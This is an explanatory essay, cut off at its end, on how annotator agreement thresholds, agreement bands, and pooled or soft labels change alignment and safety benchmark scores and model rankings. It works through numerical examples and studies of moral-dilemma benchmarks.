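# Reporting alignment evaluation results at different levels of annotator agreement

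## How agreement among raters enters an evaluation

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves as people want it to, for instance whether it refuses to help with a crime or recognises that an act is wrong. A program can rarely look up the right answer, so evaluators ask people. A *rater* is a person who labels an item, such as a model's reply to a dangerous request, and the raters who label the same item form its *panel*. Sometimes a language model, known as a *judge*, labels the items instead. Raters on a panel often disagree, and the evaluator must then decide how to turn their labels into a score.

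When three of five raters call a reply harmful and two call it harmless, an evaluator can handle it in several ways. The reply counts as harmful if the evaluator follows the majority, but as harmless if a harmful label requires four votes. The evaluator can also drop the reply from the test because the panel was divided, or keep it and record that 60% of the panel called it harmful. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, labels such cases "disputed" rather than "safe" or "unsafe".

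### Vote thresholds and inclusion thresholds

The *agreement level* of an item is the share of its panel that chose the most common label, here 3 of 5. When two options receive A and B votes, it equals max(A, B) / (A + B), so it is never below one half. *HATS* (2026), a dataset of human choices between speech-recognition transcripts, uses this formula.

A *vote threshold* is the number of raters who must choose a label, such as "harmful", for an item to receive it. Moving this threshold changes labels but keeps every item in the test. An *inclusion threshold* is the level of agreement an item must reach for the evaluator to score it, so moving it changes which items are scored but not their labels.

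| Votes for "harmful" | Agreement level | Label at a vote threshold of 3 | Label at a vote threshold of 4 | Inclusion threshold of 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | harmless | harmless | stays, harmless |
| 1 | 4 of 5 | harmless | harmless | stays, harmless |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | harmless | harmless | leaves the test |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | harmful | harmless | leaves the test |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | harmful | harmful | stays, harmful |
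| 5 | 5 of 5 | harmful | harmful | stays, harmful |

The vote threshold sets how many votes one label needs, so raising it from three to four affects only the reply with three votes. The inclusion threshold treats the labels alike, so the same change removes the reply with two votes as well. It can also make a test much smaller. Of the 1,000 items in *HATS*, 819 meet a 70% threshold and 371 have unanimous agreement.

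Researchers use "consensus" for both vote thresholds, which determine an item's label, and inclusion thresholds, which determine whether an item stays in the test. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) uses the word for a vote threshold. Its majority-vote method averages votes coded 0 and 1 and assigns the label 1 if the average reaches a cutoff *t*, which is ½ by default. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer useful help that the user did not ask for, likewise uses "human majority consensus" to mean the majority label. But *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) puts the heading "Consensus" over its rules for discarding items, which are inclusion thresholds. The word also appears in the name of a medical benchmark, OpenAI's HealthBench Consensus. Readers therefore have to check which meaning applies.

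### Agreement bands, pooled labels and soft labels

An evaluator can avoid a single cutoff by grouping items into *agreement bands* according to how much their raters agreed, then scoring each band separately. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) uses five raters for every conversation turn and three bands. A turn has a "plurality" if two labels match, a "majority" if three or four match, and full agreement if all five match. About a quarter of the data has full agreement.

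The same band name can mean different levels of agreement in different studies. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) sorted the items of three software-engineering benchmarks into high, partial and low agreement. On the panels of three, "high" means that all three raters gave the same score. Panels of nine almost never agree unanimously, so "high" there means that at least five raters matched the panel's median. Five of nine is a smaller share than the three of five in the example above, which most people would call a split. For the panels of six, they used a different measure, the distance between the highest and lowest score.

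Whether or not a test uses bands, the evaluator needs a reference to score against. It can be a *pooled label*, a single label made from a panel's ratings, usually the majority or, on a numerical scale, the median. It can also be a *soft label*, the full distribution of the ratings, such as 60% harmful and 40% harmless. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) gives the example of Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. If 3 of 10 raters find a text toxic, Perspective's developers train the system on a score of 0.3.

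Pooling results treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous vote, although the narrow majority deserves less trust. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), three judges labelled answers from two multimodal models by majority vote, and two human raters then checked a sample of 100 answers. Where the judges had been unanimous, both raters matched the majority on every answer they labelled. On the 18 answers where the judges had split two to one, the raters matched the majority only 66.7% and 77.8% of the time. The gap is wide, but 18 answers is a small sample.

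### Krippendorff's alpha

The agreement level describes one item. For a set of items, the plain percentage of matching ratings can mislead. If two raters each call a random 95% of replies harmless, they will still agree on about 90% of them.

*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement among raters of the same item to the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that raters of the same item disagree more than they would by chance. For ordered scales, one version treats a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend alpha for panels in which not every rater sees every item. For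 other designs, they suggest Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, which also correct for chance.

A single alpha can cover items with very different levels of agreement. For ratings of how adequately a summary describes a piece of code, He and colleagues found an alpha of 0.75 overall, 0.54 in the partial-agreement band and 0.01 in the low-agreement band. For conciseness, the low band's alpha was −0.23. The high band's alpha is necessarily 1.00 because the band includes only items with three identical ratings. Sorting items by agreement also explains some of the drop in the other bands.

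Alpha and similar statistics also depend on what the raters are judging. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to evaluate long-form answers, reports substantially higher agreement when the comparison covers three clearly different systems than when it covers six, several of them close in quality. Low agreement may therefore mean only that the systems are hard to tell apart.

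### What the evaluation ranks

Thresholds enter three kinds of ranking, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

Some evaluations rank *target models*, the models being evaluated, by how often they misbehave. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, raters marked each model's replies as acceptable or unacceptable from a parent's point of view. A model's score is the share of its replies marked unacceptable. Raising the vote threshold for "unacceptable" cannot raise any model's score, but it may lower one model's score more than another's. Because each model writes its own replies, an inclusion threshold may also remove more items for one model than for another, so they are scored on different sets of items.

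Other evaluations rank models by how well they match human answers. The ETHICS dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues tests every model on the same scenarios, using the panel's answers as the key. On everyday moral judgments, RoBERTa-large gave the expected answer 90.4% of the time and ALBERT-xxlarge 85.1%. These scores measure how well a model predicts what people think is wrong, so a model could score well and still behave badly.

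The third ranking orders judges by how well they stand in for raters. In *ProactBench*, a GPT-5.4 judge gave the same grade (fail, partial or pass) as the human majority on 29 of 45 items, or 64.4%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a person would have matched the majority. For comparison, the *held-out rater baseline* is one human rater's score against the pooled label of the other raters on the same items. He and colleagues hold out each rater in turn so that the baseline doesn't depend on one person's habits.

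Even this baseline can be misleading on contested items. Items fall in the low band because their raters disagreed, and the same ratings are then used to measure how well humans agree on them. The human score is therefore low partly because of how the items were sorted, while the judge played no part in the sorting. This distortion is called a *selection effect*.

A *rank reversal* occurs when moving the threshold or the agreement band changes which of two models scores better. A reversal between judges does not establish one between target models, but the two are connected. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that an evaluator who picks a poor judge will then misestimate how often the target model misbehaves.

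### Why raters disagree

If a panel of five raters splits three to two, the votes alone don't show why they disagreed. Kraus and Kroll divide disagreement into noise, which hides the true label, and signal, which reflects the raters' beliefs and experience. These two kinds of disagreement should be handled differently.

The simplest source of disagreement is a slip, such as a tired rater misreading a reply or clicking the wrong button. Adding raters and taking a majority vote helps, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out when most raters are right most of the time.

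Majority voting helps much less when an item is unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity, where the item lacks the context needed to interpret it, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. Adding raters would only measure more precisely how people guess. The remedy is to add the missing context or define the term. Kraus and Kroll advise a small pilot study to find such problems early, but they also warn against making the rules too strict. They retell the case of researchers who refined their coding rules for television violence until raters agreed closely. The resulting labels, which few viewers would accept, put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

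Raters also disagree because their values differ. Bhandari cites a finding by Sap and colleagues that Black raters were more likely than white raters to rate anti-Black posts as offensive. The majority label on such a post depends on who was on the panel, and more careful raters or clearer wording would not change that. Evaluators who care about these differences need to keep the distribution of ratings and record who gave them.

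Whether evaluators should worry about disagreement depends on what they asked raters to do. Bhandari adopts Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive instructions, which tell raters to apply one fixed standard, and descriptive instructions, which invite their own views. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, is prescriptive. Raters receive a safety rule and decide whether the text violates it, so a split suggests a mistake or a gap in the rule. *CAREBench* gave its raters no formal policy because it aimed to capture lay judgment. When comparing two replies, they disagreed in 29.2% of 120 cases, and that disagreement is part of what the benchmark was meant to measure.

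Finally, a rater may find both options reasonable but have to pick one. *HATS* did not allow ties, and according to its description, some raters must have chosen at random. Evaluators can avoid this by adding a "both" or "unsure" option, or by letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. This change has to come before data collection because, as Guerdan and colleagues prove, vote shares alone do not reveal how many raters found both options reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that forced choices led to the selection of judges that performed up to 31% worse.

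An agreement threshold depends only on how many raters chose each label. Five raters who were all unsure can produce the same three-to-two split as five who were all certain. An inclusion threshold meant to remove careless labels will also remove questions on which people sincerely disagree.

### Cutoffs in practice

Most benchmarks built on panels set a cutoff for how many raters must agree, often in a single sentence of the methods. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts label each reply safe or unsafe, and the majority label becomes the gold standard. All three agreed on 97.88% of replies, so a different rule could change the labels of only about 2%. *BabelSafe* uses harder material, written to fall near the boundary of its rules. Individual raters matched the dataset's label for a reply 72.6% of the time, while the majority of ten raters matched it for 82.7% of replies. A majority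 requires more than half the votes, and a five-to-five tie counts as a failure to match.

The usual example of a fixed proportion is Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million online comments introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). Raters labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) explains that each comment carries the fraction of raters who considered it toxic, and that test comments at 0.5 or above count as toxic. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* gives the same cutoff for the public competition that used the data, and *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) applies it too. Unlike the rule in *BabelSafe*, this cutoff counts a tie as toxic, so two votes on a panel of four are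 enough, whereas a "more than half" rule would require three.

Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff for raters' votes "a policy determination", and their estimates of how common toxicity is change with it. Borkan and colleagues criticised earlier measures of bias for fixing a threshold on the classifier's score, a choice that "can drastically change results", and proposed measures that don't need one. But someone must divide the comments into toxic and non-toxic before using those measures, so they still depend on a cutoff for the raters' votes.

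The ETHICS dataset uses rater agreement as a filter. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases rather than moral dilemmas, so they had new raters relabel each item and discarded items with low agreement. For justice, duties and short everyday scenarios, at least 4 of 5 raters had to agree. Character traits required agreement from all 3 raters, and rankings of pleasant and unpleasant events required a majority of 7. Longer stories, taken from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The average score across the dataset therefore combines results on items selected at thresholds from a bare majority to unanimity. Hendrycks and colleagues also built a separate set of about 1,000 contested stories, on which the vote was within ten points of an even split. Stories with agreement between 60% and 95% appear in neither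 set.

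## What a change of threshold does to scores and rankings

Moving a threshold can change every model's score without changing the ranking. If model A leads model B by 3 points, B has to gain more than 3 points on A to overtake it, so the gaps between models matter as much as the threshold. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured a comparable disturbance by replacing expert raters with crowdworkers in a comparison of six models. The resulting change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Models less than about 4.3 points apart therefore had at least a 5% chance of swapping places, and a pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance. No models swapped, but Jha attributes much of that stability to the wide gaps between them.

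### Inclusion thresholds

When two models answer the same items, each model's score is an average of its scores in the agreement bands that remain in the test, weighted by the number of items in each band. A's lead over B is therefore

lead = (n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

where n is the number of items in a band and d is A's lead in that band. If A is level or ahead in every band, no inclusion threshold can put B in front. A reversal requires A to lead in some bands and trail in others.

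In a hypothetical test of 100 items, all five annotators agree on 40 items, four of five agree on 30, and three of five agree on the other 30. Model A matches the majority label on 95% of the first group, 80% of the second and 50% of the third. Model B matches it on 90%, 80% and 70%, respectively.

| Items in the test | Number of items | A matches | B matches | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 77 (77.0%) | 81 (81.0%) | B |
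| At least 4 of 5 | 70 | 62 (88.6%) | 60 (85.7%) | A |
| 5 of 5 only | 40 | 38 (95.0%) | 36 (90.0%) | A |

B leads A by six items where the panel split three to two, but trails by two where the panel was unanimous. Dropping the three-to-two items removes B's entire lead.

A overtakes B at both stricter thresholds, but by only two items each time. Even if A alone was right on two items and B alone on none, a fair coin would give a split that uneven half the time. B's four-item lead on the full test could also be due to chance. In the case most favourable to B, B alone was right on six items and A alone on two, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

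The ranking doesn't always reverse when each model leads in some bands, because the size of the bands matters too. B's 20-point lead at 3 of 5 amounts to six items because that band has 30 items. If the band had ten items, the lead would be two items and the models would tie on the full test. With fewer than ten, A would lead at every threshold.

The share of items that a threshold removes also limits which models can swap ranks. Suppose it removes a share w of the items, and model A leads model B by g on the rest. B can be ahead on the full test only if g is less than w / (1 − w), because B's lead on the removed items cannot exceed 100 points. The experts in *Beyond Binary Labels* were unanimous on 97.88% of replies. If all models were scored on the same items with that much agreement, requiring unanimity could reverse the order of only those within about 2.2 points of each other. In *HATS*,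 a 70% threshold removes 18.1% of the items, which raises the limit to 22 points. Requiring unanimity removes 62.9%, so a lead of any size could reverse.

All of this assumes that the models are scored on the same items. When each model writes its own replies, a change of threshold can reverse the ranking even if the same model is better in every agreement band. Suppose raters are unanimous on 80 of model P's 100 replies and call 8 of those 80 harmful. They split on the other 20, and the majority calls 10 of those harmful. For model Q, they are unanimous on 50 replies, 4 of them harmful, and split on 50, of which the majority calls 20 harmful. Q has a lower harmful rate than P on unanimous replies (8% against 10%) and on split replies (40% against 50%), but a higher rate over all 100 (24% against 18%), because more of its replies are split.

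Q has a lower harm rate than P among both unanimous replies (8% against 10%) and contested ones (40% against 50%). Its overall rate is higher, at 24% against 18%, because half of its replies are contested, and harm is more common among contested replies. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. An evaluator who kept only the unanimous replies would rank Q as safer, while one who kept all the replies would rank P as safer.

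### Vote thresholds

Changing the vote threshold can produce much larger reversals. Suppose two target models write 100 outputs each. All five raters flag 10 of model X's outputs as harmful, and no rater flags the rest. All five flag 2 of model Y's outputs, and exactly two raters flag another 20.

| Votes needed for "harmful" | X's harm rate | Y's harm rate | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22% | X |
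| 2 | 10% | 22% | X |
| 3 | 10% | 2% | Y |
| 4 | 10% | 2% | Y |
| 5 | 10% | 2% | Y |

If the outputs are independent, the 12-point and 8-point gaps are both more than twice their standard errors. More data would probably not resolve the conflict, because the models fail in different ways. X produces more outputs that everyone considers harmful, while Y produces more that only a minority considers harmful. The choice between them depends on whether two votes out of five reflect careless raters or a harm that only some people recognise.

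A vote threshold of k ranks two models by the share of their outputs that receive at least k harm votes. If one model's share is never above the other's, changing k cannot reverse their ranking. If its share is higher at one k and lower at another, those two thresholds give opposite rankings.

Economists face the same problem when they count people as poor if they are deprived in at least k respects, such as 5 out of 10. *Conditions for the Most Robust Poverty Comparisons* (Yalonetzky, 2011) presents a result by Alkire and Foster that one group has no more poverty than another at every cutoff if and only if its distribution of deprivations is better in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance*. The condition for harm votes is the same, with votes in place of deprivations.

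The condition also determines the order of the models' average harm votes. With five raters, the average share of raters who object equals the mean of the harm rates at thresholds one to five. A model whose rate is not higher at any threshold therefore can't have a higher average. The reverse doesn't hold, since two models can have the same average even when their rates cross. X and Y each receive 50 of a possible 500 harm votes, so they tie at 10%, even though their rankings conflict at every threshold.

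Many pairs of models will have curves that cross only slightly, and a strict dominance test leaves these pairs unranked. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a relaxed test based on a violation ratio, which measures how far two distributions depart from dominance. An evaluator can accept dominance when the ratio is small, but then has to choose a cutoff again. To rank several models without a cutoff, the paper compares each model's violation ratios against all the others. Relaxing the test wouldn't help with X and Y, because Y is 12 points worse at each of two thresholds and 8 points better at each of three, so the differences add up to 24 points in each direction.

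When the panel's labels serve as an answer key, as in the ETHICS dataset, raising the threshold from three votes to four changes the correct answer on every item with exactly three votes. If there are only two possible answers, every model marked right on such an item is then marked wrong, and vice versa.

Relabelling a group of items therefore moves the gap between two models twice as far as removing them. In the 100-item test, suppose the 30 most divided items all had three votes for "wrong". Removing them turns B's four-item lead into a two-item lead for A. Relabelling them gives A 77 matches and B 69, a lead of eight. In a real test, some three-to-two splits would go the other way and keep their labels, so the effect would be smaller.

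### Scoring against individual raters

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) argues that evaluators should usually score a model against each rater separately and average the scores, rather than score it against the majority label. When there are two options, a model that picks the majority label scores p, the item's agreement level, and a model that picks the other label scores 1 − p. Picking the majority label therefore scores 1 point more than picking the other label on a unanimous item, 0.6 more when 4 of 5 raters agree, and 0.2 more when 3 of 5 agree.

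This is enough to reverse the ranking of A and B without dropping any items. A's two-item lead on the unanimous items adds 2 points to its score, while B's six-item lead on the most divided items adds 1.2. A therefore scores 73.4 to B's 72.6, although B leads 81 to 77 against the majority labels. Resnick and colleagues also prove that such conflicts can persist for majority-vote panels of any size above one.

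Resnick and colleagues' case for individual scoring applies when raters' differing judgments are all valid, or when a mistake on an obvious item is worse than one on a borderline item. It no longer holds if every item has one true answer and all mistakes are equally bad. They show that in that case, without access to the true answers, no panel size guarantees the right ranking.

### The coin-toss model

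Even without a reversal, disagreement can make good and bad models hard to tell apart. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this by treating an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If a share p of experts choose the majority label on an item, another expert with similar training will choose it with probability p. The model assumes that the reference is a majority label and that answers to different items are independent. For N items with the same p:

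- Expected accuracy = p
- Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)
- Chance of at least r matches = the sum, for k from r to N, of C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The formula is the standard binomial one for the number of heads in N coin tosses.

Someone who guesses at random between two labels has an expected accuracy of 50%. A typical expert leads this guesser by 40 points when p is 0.9, by 10 points when p is 0.6 and not at all when p is 0.5. When there are four labels, the guesser expects 25%, so the expert's lead disappears only as p approaches 0.25. Elangovan and colleagues calculate how likely a rater is to reach a score of 50% or 80%:

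| Agreement level p | At least 50 of 100 | At least 80 of 100 | At least 5 of 10 | At least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (guessing among four labels) | 0.000007% | practically 0 | 8% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 (guessing between two labels) | 54% | 0.00000006% | 62% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 0.0016% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |

A score of 60% can thus be normal for a competent person on contested items. The table also shows that scores from bands with few items can be misleading. With p at 0.6, a typical expert scores 80% or higher about one time in six on ten items, but almost never on 100 items.

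The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large a band should be. For an expert's expected lead over a guesser to equal two standard errors, a band needs about 9 items when p is 0.9, but nearly 200 when p is 0.6. With fewer contested items, the guesser will sometimes come out ahead by luck. This simple model explains why gaps narrow and why small samples produce accidental reversals, but it doesn't predict that the guesser will win on average. A lasting reversal needs some other cause, such as one evaluated model being better at judging borderline cases.

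Results on language inference fit this picture. In these tests, a model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Elangovan and colleagues sorted earlier results for four models by how many of five raters had agreed. On MNLI-matched, one of the standard datasets, accuracy was as follows:

| Agreement level | Items | Typical rater (predicted) | Sonnet | Mistral Large | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
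|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5,759 | 100% | 89% | 87% | 75% | 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 2,457 | 80% | 78% | 75% | 68% | 63% |
| 3 of 5 | 1,599 | 60% | 61% | 59% | 55% | 50% |

The gap between the best and worst model falls from 20 points to 11, but the order of the models never changes. The gap also narrows on two other language-inference datasets, from 21 points to 10 and from 22 to 10, and again no model overtakes another between these bands. The most divided bands have around 1,500 items each, so the standard error of a score is a little over one point and the larger differences can still be detected. On chest X-rays, by contrast, Elangovan and colleagues found that a weaker model overtook a stronger one at 3 of 5 agreement.

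In these results, Sonnet looks as good as a typical rater on the contested items but falls 11 points short on the unanimous ones, so an evaluator who saw only the contested band could easily overrate it. High agreement makes a high score possible but does not guarantee one. G-Eval, a method that uses a language model to grade summaries, matched the majority grade for fluency on only 1.1% of 1,191 unanimous items.

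A model can score higher than p. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, distinguishes between scoring against one random rater and scoring against a majority. If 60% of people choose one label, no answer can match a random person more than 60% of the time, but a model that always gives the majority's answer would score 100% against the majority labels. A model that scores above p on contested items may have been lucky, or it may predict the majority view better than an individual person does. Elangovan and colleagues emphasise luck, which becomes a weaker explanation as the number of items grows.

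### Rare labels and F1

Harmful replies may be rare in safety tests, which makes accuracy a poor measure. If 1% of replies are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Evaluators therefore often use *F1*, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, with *recall*, the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

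The coin-toss model gives an expected value for F1 as well. If m is the share of items whose majority label is positive, a typical rater has

- Precision = mp / (mp + (1 − m)(1 − p))
- Recall = p
- F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

The last formula uses the expected numbers of correct and incorrect labels. It gives these values:

| Agreement level p | F1 when 1% are positive | F1 when 10% are positive | F1 when 50% are positive |
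|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Even at 90% agreement, a typical rater has an F1 of 0.15 when 1% of the items are positive. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 would be harmful, and the rater would catch 90 of them. The rater would also flag 990 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only 8% of the flags would be correct.

An inclusion threshold can therefore change F1 by changing the mix of labels. Suppose a test has 40% positives and p is 0.8, which gives a typical rater an F1 of 0.76. If a stricter threshold raises p to 0.95 but reduces the share of positives to 4%, F1 drops to 0.60, although accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. A reader who saw only the F1 scores might conclude that the rater did worse on the clearer items. To compare F1 across bands, readers need to know the share of positives in each.

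### Observed and true agreement

So far, p has stood for both the agreement within a panel and the agreement among everyone who could have served on it. With five raters, these can differ widely. If 70% of all possible raters would answer "yes" to a question, a randomly chosen panel of five will be unanimous about 17% of the time (16.8% all "yes" and 0.2% all "no"). A panel of three would be unanimous 37% of the time, and a panel of ten about 3%. Unanimity on a small panel is therefore much weaker evidence of consensus among all possible raters than unanimity on a large one.

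The table shows where a yes-or-no item would land with a panel of five.

| True share for the more popular answer | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Panel's majority picks the less popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 34% | 58% | 32% |
| 70% | 17% | 39% | 44% | 16% |
| 80% | 33% | 42% | 26% | 6% |
| 90% | 59% | 33% | 8% | 1% |

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the share of m random raters who choose a given answer is an unbiased estimate of the true share p, with variance p(1 − p)/m. With five raters and a true share of 70%, the standard deviation is about 20 points, which is the difference between one band and the next.

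In small panels, however, the agreement level makes people look more united than they are, because it always uses whichever answer got more votes. When the true share is 70%, the average agreement level in a panel of five is about 75%. When people are evenly divided, it is 69%, since five votes can't split evenly. Inoshita deals with a related bias in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels with an average of 3.4 raters per text. With seven emotion categories, the estimated minimum error for predicting a random rater's label ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on how the calculation corrected for the small panels.

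An evaluator who keeps only unanimous items will still keep some contested ones. Suppose the true share of annotators who would agree on the label is 95% for half of a test's items and 60% for the other half. About one in ten of the unanimous items will come from the contested half. Scores for each agreement band then mix the two kinds of item, which can make a difference between models harder to see if it exists on only one kind.

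Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, tested how well small panels reflect wider opinion. They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 language-inference items on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. One item described a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and raters had to judge the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five said the statement followed from the description, but 93 of the 100 new raters said it neither followed from the description nor contradicted it.

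Chance alone could produce many such changes. If a share p of raters would choose the more popular answer to a yes-or-no item, a three-to-two split favours the other answer with probability 1 − p, which is 30% when p is 0.7. The comparison is only approximate because language inference has three labels and the new raters went through their own screening. Nie and colleagues also collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items whose original five labels had all agreed. The new labels showed some disagreement on these items too, with an average entropy (a measure of spread that is zero when everyone agrees) of 0.31, against 0.80 for the contested SNLI items.

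Errors in the majority label also shrink the gaps between models. Suppose two models match the more popular answer on 80% and 70% of items whose true share is 60%. The majority of a five-person panel picks that answer only 68% of the time. If the models' mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, their expected scores are 61% and 57%, so a 10-point difference becomes less than 4. The better model still leads on average within such a group of items, but the order is more likely to reverse by chance.

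A new panel could also change the comparison between X and Y. If 40% of all possible raters object to each of Y's 20 borderline outputs, a new panel would give about six of them at least three harm votes. Y's harm rate at a threshold of three would then rise from 2% to about 8%, close to X's 10%. The original panel's large gap would have depended partly on which five people rated the outputs. The same uncertainty contributes to the selection effect that He and colleagues describe.

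## Studies of contested moral judgments

People can understand a moral dilemma and still disagree about it, so agreement thresholds might matter more for moral judgments than for other tasks. Studies of moral judgment show that models differ more from human opinion on dilemmas that divide people more. They offer much less evidence on whether model rankings also change.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

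*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with the users of r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. In each judgment, a commenter finds the poster's behaviour either acceptable or unacceptable.

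The researchers put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments. They then compared the two sets of answers:

distance = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable" |

If 60% of commenters and 90% of a model's answers call the behaviour acceptable, the distance is 0.30, and a lower distance is better. The reference is a soft label (here, 60%) rather than the majority's verdict. Russo and colleagues also tested a "council", which pools answers from several models. The table shows average distances at two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question again, with hardly any variation at 0.

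| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| o1 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 | 0.38 |

To see where the errors came from, Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five agreement bands, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0. At temperature 1, the models came close to the commenters in the top band. When the commenters were almost evenly split, the average distance rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models (which here include o1 and o3-mini) and 0.30 for the council.

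The council therefore stays ahead of the GPT models, by 0.03 overall and about 0.04 near an even split. For the other models, the paper discusses only overall averages. Its significance tests rank the council first, the GPT models second and the other families behind them, but they pool all the dilemmas, so they don't show whether that order holds within each band. The study is good evidence that the errors grow with disagreement, but it leaves open whether any models change rank between bands.

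The ranking of the ten models changes with temperature. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ties for fourth at temperature 1 and comes last at temperature 0.

### Why distance grows near an even split

A model that always gives the same answer to a dilemma has a share of either 0 or 1. If commenters split 55 to 45, its distance from their share is at least 0.45. If they split 95 to 5 and the model gives the majority answer, the distance is only 0.05. Much of the pattern in the bands could therefore come from models giving the same answer every time.

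Two hypothetical models show how strong this effect is. One always gives the majority's answer, and the other picks either answer with equal probability. The table uses the midpoint of each band and ignores sampling error.

| Agreement level | Always gives the majority's answer | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
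| 0.9–1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All bands, equally weighted | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two models tie overall, but their ranking reverses between the top and bottom bands. GPT-4o-mini's average of 0.25 is no better than either model's. A rank reversal on this measure could therefore simply mean that one model varies its answers more than another, not that it understands contested dilemmas better.

In the lowest band, a model that never varied its answers would have a distance of at least 0.40, so the GPT models, at 0.34, must have given mixed answers to some dilemmas. Russo and colleagues still found that even the best models often settled on a single judgment. In the 2025 version of the paper, they add that that judgment was usually "acceptable".

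In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) also found that models repeat themselves on dilemmas from the same forum. They sampled 15 verdicts per dilemma from four models at temperature 0.4. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always repeated one verdict, while DeepSeek V3 varied more. Variation in a model's verdicts is not evidence that people disagree, because it may be noise.

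Russo and colleagues reduced the distance by prompting the models with sets of moral values, such as autonomy or honesty, sampled according to how often commenters mentioned them on similar topics. The average distance fell from 0.22 for the council to 0.08, and on low-agreement dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

The figure of 0.05 is surprisingly low. When humans split evenly on a dilemma, a model that chose each option with 50% probability would still differ from the human result by about 0.07 on average, by chance, with 32 answers per dilemma. Averaging over repeated runs could explain the lower figure, but the paper doesn't describe doing this for the main result.

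Russo and colleagues describe the bands as equally wide, yet each contains either 323 or 324 dilemmas. Bands of equal width would rarely divide real data so evenly, and the paper gives no explanation. If the bands are instead fifths of the data, their true boundaries differ from the stated ones.

### Reddit commenters as a panel

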